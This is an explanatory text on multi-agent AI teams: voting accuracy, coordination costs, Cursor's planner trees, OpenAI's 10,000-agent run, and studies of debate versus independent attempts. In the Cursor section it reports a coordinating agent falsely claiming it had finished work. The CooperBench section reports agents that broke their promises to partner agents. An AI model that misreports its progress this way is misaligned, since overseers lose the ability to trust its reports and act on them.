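Five agents now have to meet. The team earns 10 if all five reach the right site and 0 otherwise, and each agent's observation is still right with probability 0.8. If each follows its own observation, they earn 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.28. If they agree in advance to go to A, they earn 5.0, which is the no-communication value.

Suppose instead that some of the agents broadcast what they saw and all five go where the majority of the broadcasts point. They always end up together, so their expected payoff before communication costs is 10 times the probability that the majority is right. Adding a speaker to an odd number of speakers never raises that probability because, as with two agents, the last report can at most create a tie. The table shows the expected payoff after subtracting the communication cost.

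| Agents that broadcast | Free | 0.3 per broadcast | 0.5 per broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 7.70 | **7.50** |
| 3 | 8.96 | **8.06** | 7.46 |
| 5 | **9.42** | 7.92 | 6.92 |

If communication is free, all five agents should broadcast. With a penalty of 0.3 per broadcast, three should, and with a penalty of 0.5, only one should. The number falls because the first broadcast adds 3.0 to the team's reward, the next two add 0.96 together, and the last two add only 0.46 together. At a penalty of 0.5, a team in which all five broadcast would earn 0.58 less than a team with one broadcaster. Having all five broadcast is best only when the penalty is below 0.23, and silence is best when it is above 3.0.

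The communication cost of a broadcast grows with the team because more agents read it. Suppose the cost of 0.3 consists of 0.1 for sending and 0.05 for each of four readers. If five more agents join who also have to reach the site, a broadcast costs 0.55, and the best number of speakers falls from three to one.

The agents can also save messages by reporting in turn. If the first two reports agree, a third can't change the majority, so the third agent stays silent. This happens 68% of the time, so the team gets the accuracy of three reports while sending 2.32 on average. At a price of 0.5 it earns 7.80, more than any row of the table. At a price of 0.3, a team of five that reports in turn until the majority is settled sends 3.63 reports on average and earns 8.33. Reporting in turn takes up to three steps for a team of three and five for a team of five, instead of one, so it suits a fast channel.

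All these gains depend on the agents making independent errors. Suppose a common cause, such as fog, makes all five agents see the same thing in half of the meetings. Three broadcasts then yield 8.48 instead of 8.96, and at a communication cost of 0.3, one speaker is again the best choice.

This problem is marked among copies of the same language model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 openly available models in teams of up to 30 copies. On a set of school mathematics problems, one copy answered 34.3% correctly. At least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the problems, but taking the most common answer achieved almost none of that possible gain. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, adding copies only makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

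Fortuna and Bertalanič use a standard formula for the *effective team size*, the number of independent agents whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual team:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors. With $\rho = 0.9$, 30 agents provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent agents, and no team can provide more than $1/\rho$ independent agents would. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate whether extra agents still add independent evidence, which requires less testing than trying every team size.

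Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. On the school problems, accuracy rose by 26.5 points when each agent had one peer and by 26.6 points when it had 29. A pair needs two readings per round and a team of 30 needs 870, so the extra 868 readings increased the gain by only 0.1 points. The messages may explain little of the gain even in pairs, because the agents had to answer before explaining in the first round, and revising gave most of them their first chance to reason before they answered.

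### How far the work divides and how often the parts must agree

Agents can also split up work instead of pooling evidence. *Amdahl's law*, from the study of computers with several processors, limits how much time this can save. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, $n$ workers are faster than one by a factor of at most

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

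With $p = 0.9$, five workers can be 3.6 times as fast as one. With $p = 0.5$, no number of workers can be more than twice as fast.

The law treats communication as free, so under it another worker never does harm. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, of which 90 can run in parallel. The agents have to bring their work into agreement $r$ times, and each time the busiest agent reads $n-1$ reports at one minute each. The job then takes

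$$10 + \frac{90}{n} + r(n-1) \text{ minutes}$$

| Times the parts must agree | Best number of agents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, with free communication | no limit | approaches 10 |
| 1 | 9 or 10 | 28 |
| 4 | 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 3 | 60 |
| 40 | 2 | 95 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

The best number of agents is close to $\sqrt{90/r}$, so a team whose parts must agree four times as often should have about half as many agents. The star and the all-to-all exchange finish in about the same time here, since in both some agent reads $n-1$ reports, but the all-to-all exchange takes much more total work. With ten agents and one round, it uses 90 minutes of the agents' time, as much as the whole divisible part of the job, while the star uses 18 minutes.

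Arranging agents in a tree shortens the time it takes to read their reports. If each report takes a minute to read, one coordinator needs 100 minutes to read the reports of 100 workers. Ten sub-coordinators working in parallel could each read ten reports and send a one-minute summary to the top coordinator. The reading would then take 20 minutes, but each summary leaves out some detail.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared the speedups of language-model teams with those predicted by Amdahl's law. Teams of one to five agents worked on 20 programming subtasks that depended on one another a little, partly or almost entirely. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent. Jobs with many independent subtasks gained the most, as the law predicts. On jobs made up mostly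 of dependent subtasks, teams were only 1.13 times as fast on average and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

When the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated by message, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of one agent. Agents edited the same file at once, rewrote each other's work and started subtasks before finishing the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. But fast agents could take over work from slow ones, so the average agent waited 1.4 seconds per round for the slowest, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

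### From a locked file to a tree of planners

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had the same trouble with larger teams, as its researcher Wilson Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Its agents first had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, where each checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. A lock let only one agent use the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or crashed while holding it, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

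If each agent must hold the file's lock for a fraction $f$ of its working time, at most $1/f$ agents can stay busy. A throughput equal to that of two or three agents suggests that each agent held the lock for between a third and a half of the time a task took.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

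In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the arrangements that followed. A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge ran in a fixed sequence, but every cycle had to wait for the slowest worker. A single agent that planned and managed continuously did better at first, but then began to stop at random, do the work itself and report that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin attributes this to giving it too many roles at once.

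The version that lasted is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Each worker carries out a single task on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report, with its findings and concerns, to the planner that asked for the work. The amount each worker communicates therefore doesn't grow with the size of the team.

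Cursor also removed two checks. At first, all work passed through one integrator agent, and hundreds of workers queued behind it. A rule that every code change be free of errors slowed work just as badly, because a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin's team instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a clean-up pass before release. The system built a working but rough web browser in about a week, and Lin told Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

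Workers that don't talk to each other can still make conflicting changes to shared files. In a follow-up, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared the browser system with a newer one on the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both systems ran the same model, Grok 4.5. Lin's team stopped the old system in its second hour, after more than 70,000 merge conflicts, cases where agents had made incompatible changes to the same file. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite it had not seen. The old system also made changes about 70 times as fast, so counting changes would have made it look far more productive.

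The new system gives each design decision to one planner and records it in a shared document. Code that relies on a decision carries a reference to that document, so a change reaches every agent it affects without a round of messages. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts, and several reviewers look at the work from different angles. Lin's team made all these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

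The tree also allowed cheaper models to be used as workers. A run with a strong planner (Claude Opus 4.8) and a cheap model for the workers cost $1,339, while a run with the frontier model GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, with similar quality. The planners use few of the tokens, so most of the reading is billed at the workers' lower price.

### One comparison of five arrangements

Cursor tried its arrangements one after another on a single kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The arrangements were a single agent, independent agents whose outputs the system merely joined together, a star with a coordinator, an all-to-all debate, and a hybrid of the star and the debate. The researchers gave every arrangement the same total computing budget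 and tested 260 configurations. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent on five of the tasks.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Star | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
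| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The percentages are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings once. Making an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the previous one. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though the agent doing the work had access to both, and spent its budget on messages about them.

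Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. An agent that already does well leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further cases.

The 45% threshold is less exact than it sounds. A team with all-to-all debate beat a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45%. On the sixth kind of task, work at a computer's command line, the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, yet a star did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues also computed the threshold from two fitted coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The term behind the falling returns was no longer clearly significant either once they accounted for all 260 configurations coming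 from only six benchmarks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

Their full formula for predicting success has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in cases left out of the fit. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. The full formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases left out, but those came from the same benchmarks as the cases used to fit it. Its choice is therefore a reasonable first guess for a similar task, but a weak one for a new kind of task.

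Kim and colleagues also estimated that, compared with a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, all-to-all debate 7.8 times, and a star, where the coordinator checks the work, 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Averaged over all tasks, independent agents failed 63% of the time, a star 54% and a single agent 53%. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage by design, because nothing compared their answers or took a vote.

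### What studies of team size measure

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in the all-to-all arrangement. They also argue that on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents has too little left for each agent's reasoning, but the result for Flash shows that this limit can be higher.

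Other studies also find that the best team size is modest and depends on the task. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the number of agents and then falls, while token use grows quadratically. The decline was steep in logic and algebra, where one model's accuracy fell 27% between one agent and eight. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), where agents kept a memory from one task to the next, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about five tasks. *COOP²* (2026) found that six agents in a game sent nearly twice as many messages as three, whether they were connected in a chain or a star. This roughly matches the linear growth in the first table, but the larger teams did not reliably score higher. Three agents running GPT-5.4 scored 809 when they planned independently and 267 when they had to work through a coordinator,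 because waiting for messages used up their time.

A study of web development seems to put the best team size at about eight agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight applications, such as an online shop and a library system. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose.

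Tokens per agent is a poor guide to team size, however. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens for planning regardless of team size, 5,000 for each agent's own work, and $1{,}000\,n^2$ for coordination among $n$ agents. One agent uses 70,000 tokens. Eight agents use 21,000 each, the lowest per-agent figure for any team size, but 168,000 in total. Total tokens also rose with every increase in team size in the experiment. Wu, Liang and Hu did not measure quality or speed in this test, so it can't show whether eight agents built better applications than one or finished sooner.

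They then built a star of specialised agents and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five applications. The star completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the star took a third longer. Five applications are too few to tell whether the difference in completion rates is due to chance.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

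The largest runs of 2026 seem to contradict these studies. In September, OpenAI settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics by publishing a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and that the search took 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the search in the millions of dollars.

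OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could communicate only internally. Some groups had to show that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down, and others that they can. Later, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. Dan Roberts, a researcher at the company, compared this to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). The Navier–Stokes groups also received the solution to an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, which a team of nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

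OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of it, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or three an hour. Other groups also worked on the problem, so the true figures per agent are probably lower. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a whole team had on average 4,800 tokens for reasoning, a tenth of what OpenAI's agents wrote per message, and coordination can easily use up a budget that small.

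OpenAI has not said how the 10,000 agents were connected to each other or how many read each message. If every agent had sent one message to all the others, there would have been about 100 million readings, 37 times the number of messages sent in the whole run. The company did not run a smaller team on the same problem for comparison, so nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

### Division, agreement and checking

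Mathematical research of this kind suits a large team because agents can try many approaches at once, rarely have to agree, and need only one success, provided the team can recognise it. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof, 100 attempts succeed about 10% of the time, 1,000 succeed about 63% of the time, and 10,000 almost always succeed. Voting would be useless because almost every agent is wrong. The team needs a *checker*, which tells correct results from incorrect ones. OpenAI used Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, and translating and checking the finished proof took another 17 hours. Without a checker, extra attempts add little more than the voting copies of one model did.

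Extra independent attempts also need to differ to be useful. If every copy of the model lacks the same necessary idea, every attempt will fail. This is a reason to give groups different starting points, as OpenAI did, and to have them work separately for a while before sharing what they found.

For a task with a single product, such as a program, the designer should first write down which parts depend on which. The longest chain of dependent parts sets the shortest possible time, however many agents there are. If that chain contains most of the work, one agent is probably best, as in the Minecraft task. The designer should then count the decisions that several parts share. If a single planner makes each of these decisions and writes it down, as Cursor does, the agents can read it when they need it instead of all negotiating it. If the parts still have to agree often, as in the formula above,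 a smaller team will finish sooner.

A checker's capacity is also limited, and this may cap the size of the team before anything else does. If a worker needs 60 minutes for a task and the checker needs 5 minutes to review the result, one checker can keep up with 12 workers. With 100 workers, results arrive more than eight times as fast as the checker can review them, and the queue grows throughout the run. The designer can add checkers, automate the check, or let some work through unreviewed and repair it later.

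## Test whether communication paid for itself

A team can exchange sensible messages and succeed at its task even if the messages didn't help. To find out whether they did, the designer has to run the same tasks several times and change only what the agents can tell each other.

### Five runs to compare

Suppose the agents in the meeting example have a radio that loses 10% of messages, and each message costs 0.3. Agent 1 reports the site it saw, and both go there. If agent 2 hears nothing, it follows its own observation.

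| Run | What changes | Average payoff | What the difference from the real channel measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real channel | nothing | 7.54 | – |
| Channel cut | the agents send nothing and use their best silent policy | 6.40 | the net gain from the channel: 1.14 |
| Free sharing | every observation arrives at once, intact and at no cost | 8.00 | what loss and price take away: 0.46 |
| Irrelevant messages | each report comes from a different meeting | 3.94 | how much the payoff depends on the content: 3.60 |
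| Same budget | the agents stay silent and spend the 0.3 on something else | 7.73 | whether messages were the best use of the money: −0.19 |

With irrelevant messages, agent 2 goes to the right site only half the time, so the team does much worse than with no messages. This shows that agent 2 acts on what it reads, but not how much the channel helps, because an agent that trusts its messages does worse with false messages than with none.

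In the last run, the 0.3 goes to two extra looks for each agent. Each agent goes where at least two of its three looks point. An agent is right 89.6% of the time, and both are right 80.3% of the time. The radio is therefore better than no communication but worse than the extra looks. For language models, the same-budget run is usually one agent with as many tokens as the team, or several copies that vote without reading each other's answers.

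The silent team used for comparison needs its own policy, training or instructions, because agents that rely on messages can do badly when the channel is simply cut. Suppose the agents have agreed that silence means A. If the designer switches off the radio without telling them, agent 2 always goes to A and the team earns 4.0, so the messages seem to be worth 4.0 instead of 1.6. Trained networks have a similar problem, because they can fail on any unfamiliar input, including an empty channel.

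### Messages that change nothing

Researchers who study *emergent communication* give simulated agents a channel but no language and train them until they develop their own signals. Many treated a match between an agent's signals and what it saw or did as evidence of communication. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that such a match can occur even when the agents are not communicating.

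Lowe and colleagues had two agents play games with a new payoff table in every round. Each agent could send a symbol before both acted. The agents' payoffs differed, so they weren't strictly a team. The symbols came to predict the sender's own next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans. The researchers then trained another pair, replacing every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original symbols predicted the sender's actions about as well, scoring 0.198 compared with 0.202 for the first pair, although the other agent never saw them.

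The symbols matched the actions because one network produced both. To choose an action, the network had to sort situations by the action they called for, so a symbol computed from the same internal numbers also varied with the action. When each agent had a separate network for its symbols, the score fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are linked to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where those messages affect the reader. They tested for listening by changing only the message and measuring how much the reader's choice of action shifted. It hardly shifted in 89% of rounds in the smallest games and in 99.9% in the largest. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that a reader may ignore even the most informative messages.

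The same test works on a team of language models. The designer takes a point in the log where an agent had just read a message, swaps in a different message and reruns the agent's next call several times. If the original message influenced the agent, its actions should change more often with the swap than when the designer reruns the call with the original message. That influence may be for the worse, so the test can't replace a comparison of payoffs.

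### Agents that do worse when they talk

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. For each task, the two agents had to add different features to their own copies of the same program. The features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions changed the same code in conflicting ways. The agents could message each other at any time, and a pair succeeded only if its merged code passed the tests for both features.

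Pairs running the 2025 models GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Across all five models, the average drop from one agent to a pair was 30%. Messages clearly reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate, so a designer who counted only conflicts would have thought the channel worked. In the logs, agents left direct questions unanswered, sent updates too late to be useful, and did not do what they had promised. The single agent had both feature descriptions in one context, so it started with the information that free communication would have given the pair.

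Communication can also reduce useful differences between agents. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested teams on 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles, with solutions scored by a program. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each best at some of the problems. But after one round of reading each other's full solutions, the average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, debate lowered the mixed-model team's result by 0.078 compared with independent work, but raised that of same-model teams by 0.012. These averages come from only five runs per setting.

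Debate did help mixed teams fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. They found a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, and same-model teams in 2. An overweight knapsack is easy to spot and to fix by taking something out. On another task, choosing numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, mixed teams succeeded in none of 10 runs and same-model teams in 6. Ann and colleagues suggest that criticism is useful when the model can easily find the fault.

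A simple model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), *PACE*, explains why strong agents have more to lose from talking. In each round, suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents is right, the round raises accuracy only if

$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 0.75. A group that is right 60% of the time improves to 66%, but a group that is right 85% of the time drops to 81%. In practice, both probabilities depend on how many of the other agents are right. Agents also change their answers without messages, so the designer has to measure $a$ and $b$ in a silent run as well. The model fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that teams helped less where a single agent already did well.

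### Talk or extra computation

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test.

The system also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or about 3.75 times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

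Anthropic concludes that such systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. The 90.2% therefore combines the effect of the messages with that of the extra tokens. To separate them, Anthropic would have had to give the single agent 3.75 times its usual tokens, or run several agents independently and pick the best answer. The 80% doesn't settle this either, because it is a correlation across runs and doesn't measure how well one agent can use that many tokens.

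In *The Cost of Consensus: Isolated Self-Correction Prevails Over Unguided Homogeneous Multi-Agent Debate*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made a comparison missing from their team-size experiment. Some agents revised their answers after reading those of other copies of the same model, and others revised alone. A third method was a single attempt with ten times the usual token limit and an instruction to work carefully. The table shows the percentage of hard general-knowledge questions each method answered correctly, with the tokens used in brackets.

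| Model | One attempt | One longer attempt | Revising alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3 (253) | 66.7 (619) | 66.7 (6,170) | 60.7 (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7 (786) | 70.0 (1,536) | 65.3 (12,831) | 62.0 (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0 (290) | 46.7 (1,408) | 47.7 (7,009) | 45.0 (18,723) |

Debate beat one attempt in two of the three rows, but agents that revised alone did better than debate with less than half the tokens. One longer attempt also beat debate in every row, with less than a tenth of the tokens. A paper that reported only the debate and one-attempt columns could present the gains in those two rows as a benefit of communication. The gap between revising alone and debating was larger for Ministral on hard arithmetic problems, where copies that revised alone scored 48.3% and copies that debated scored 20.7%.

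Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, point out that some earlier methods for budgeting tokens leave out the text that agents read from each other. To compare a debate fairly with independent attempts, the designer has to count this reading. Suppose $n$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages. Let $r$ be the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt that it reads. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate uses as many tokens as

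$$k = nT + (T-1)\,n(n-1)\,r$$

independent attempts. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. In the last two rounds, each agent reads four messages, which makes 40 readings. With $r = 0.3$, a reading costs 0.3 of an attempt, so the total is 15 + 40 × 0.3 = 27. A study that compares this debate with a vote among five copies gives the silent side less than a fifth of the tokens. If the agents reread every message from all earlier rounds, including their own, the number rises to 37.5.

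### What a message can add when one agent could see everything

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win at equal budgets. They use the *data processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team makes from $C$. The *mutual information* $I(Y;C)$ is the average number of bits that $C$ reveals about $Y$. The theorem states that

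$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

so processing information can't create new information about the answer. In the meeting example, an observation reveals about 0.28 bits about the right site. However cleverly agent 1 words its report, the report can't reveal more.

The lowest possible error rate also can't be higher for an agent that sees $C$ than for one that sees only $M$, because the agent with $C$ can write the same messages itself and then answer as their reader would. Pynadath and Tambe used the same kind of imitation to prove that no team can beat one that shares everything for free.

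The theorem describes ideal agents, so Tran and Kiela apply it to language models only under two conditions. The single agent and the team must have the same number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers, and the single agent must make full use of its context. If a long context confuses the single agent, a team's messages may convey more than it can extract. The theorem also doesn't prove that teams do worse, since it allows a tie if every reader has the full question as well as the messages.

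Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require chaining several facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and passed partial results from one worker to the next. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
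|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. Above that, the single agent had the best average, though its lead over debate was often small and some teams beat it with particular models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate beat the standard single agent by three to five points at every limit from 500 tokens up.

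With the same limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 alone and 480 to 570 in the sequential team. The single agent's results are more impressive because it used fewer tokens, but it also did not use its whole budget. The Gemini models often improved when Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering.

They then damaged the context, using Qwen3 with a limit of 1,000 tokens. With 30% of the context masked or replaced by random words, the single agent was still ahead. With 70%, the sequential team was better. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept at least a small lead even at the highest level. The sequential team therefore helped most when the context was corrupted, and its advantage did not come from length alone. All these tests used text questions without tools,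 so they don't cover agents that search or run code.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turned the idea of a matched budget into a procedure called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, or PACE. It records six resources for both the team and its rival:

- thinking tokens
- total tokens
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent attempts
- the number of calls to outside tools and checkers

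Two systems can rarely match on all six resources, so the researcher must declare which ones to match before seeing the results. A claim that a team beats a rival holds only if the rival had at least as much of every declared resource. To show that the team has no advantage over independent work, the researcher needs only one rival whose agents did not communicate, used no more of any declared resource, and did at least as well.

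PACE includes a proof that messages can't add information when all agents hold the same evidence. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be what every agent sees, $X_i$ what only agent $i$ sees, and $H$ the full record of the messages. If the private evidence reveals nothing further about the answer, then neither does the record:

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_n \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

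The agents write their messages using only their evidence and random choices, so the data processing inequality applies again. All the private evidence has to be considered together. For example, if three agents each hold one random bit and the question is whether the number of ones is even, no single bit reveals anything about the answer, but all three determine it.

Debate may still match or beat a vote despite this result, because real models reason better with more computation and talking is one way to use it. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is a good way.

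Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore re-examined nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues. Five of them compared teams with both a single attempt and repeated sampling, usually a vote among several independent attempts. This gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the single attempt in 123 pairs, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 gains had been clearly larger than chance. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

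In one of the nine studies, by Choi, Zhu and Li, one attempt scored 67.0% on average over 14 combinations of model and test, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a vote on five answers scored 74.7%. The vote used only the answers that the debaters had given before they started talking, so the discussion that followed added computation and lowered the score.

These figures don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations. In the one study that compared teams with a range of budgets, teams did better by 2 points.

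Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a version of the five-run test with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 exam questions, every agent saw the same text. In 200 invented problems, five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. Each agent saw only part of the evidence, and each part favoured the same wrong candidate.

| Run | Exam questions: accuracy | Tokens | Split evidence: accuracy | Tokens |
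|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with all the evidence | 40.8% | 1,172 | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote without messages | 58.1% | 13,982 | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 55.0% | 19,144 | 24.8% | 34,819 |

On the exam questions, debate raised scores by 15.9 points over a single attempt. But agents that read messages about a different question gained 14.2 points, so almost all of the improvement came without useful messages.

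On the split evidence, debate beat the silent vote by 17 points at nearly the same number of tokens, but it did worse than irrelevant messages and worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Comparing only debate and the silent vote would have made communication look successful. When all five agents named the same wrong candidate, an agent switched away from it only 4% of the time in the real debate, compared with 63% with irrelevant messages. The irrelevant messages probably just broke up the agreement and made the choices more random. They also used 48% more tokens than the debate, so the two runs aren't fully matched.

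### Reasons to split work that these tests leave out

Equal-token tests on shared questions measure whether talking is a better use of tokens than thinking alone. They can't show whether a team is useful when the evidence starts out in different places, the material is too long for one agent, or the work has to be finished quickly, so each of these cases needs its own test.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes tasks in which agents with different facts had to agree on an option. In one task, the agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. But one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge on the way to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.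 Two others hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. The team can see that North Hill is best only by combining what all four know.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, teams that talked were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Before talking, the agents were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Talking therefore helped, but teams still missed most of the gain that free communication would have given them. Longer discussions and larger groups didn't solve the problem. Talking added 35 points with three agents but less than one point with seven.

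Li and colleagues then tested whether teams failed because agents didn't share their facts or because they couldn't use them. In one run on 18 tasks, each agent's first message automatically contained every fact it had. GPT-4.1 teams rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts but hadn't volunteered them. A short protocol recovered much of this gain without forcing full disclosure, with GPT-4.1 teams reaching 80.0%. In two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the favourite option might be wrong, and then all summed up and voted.

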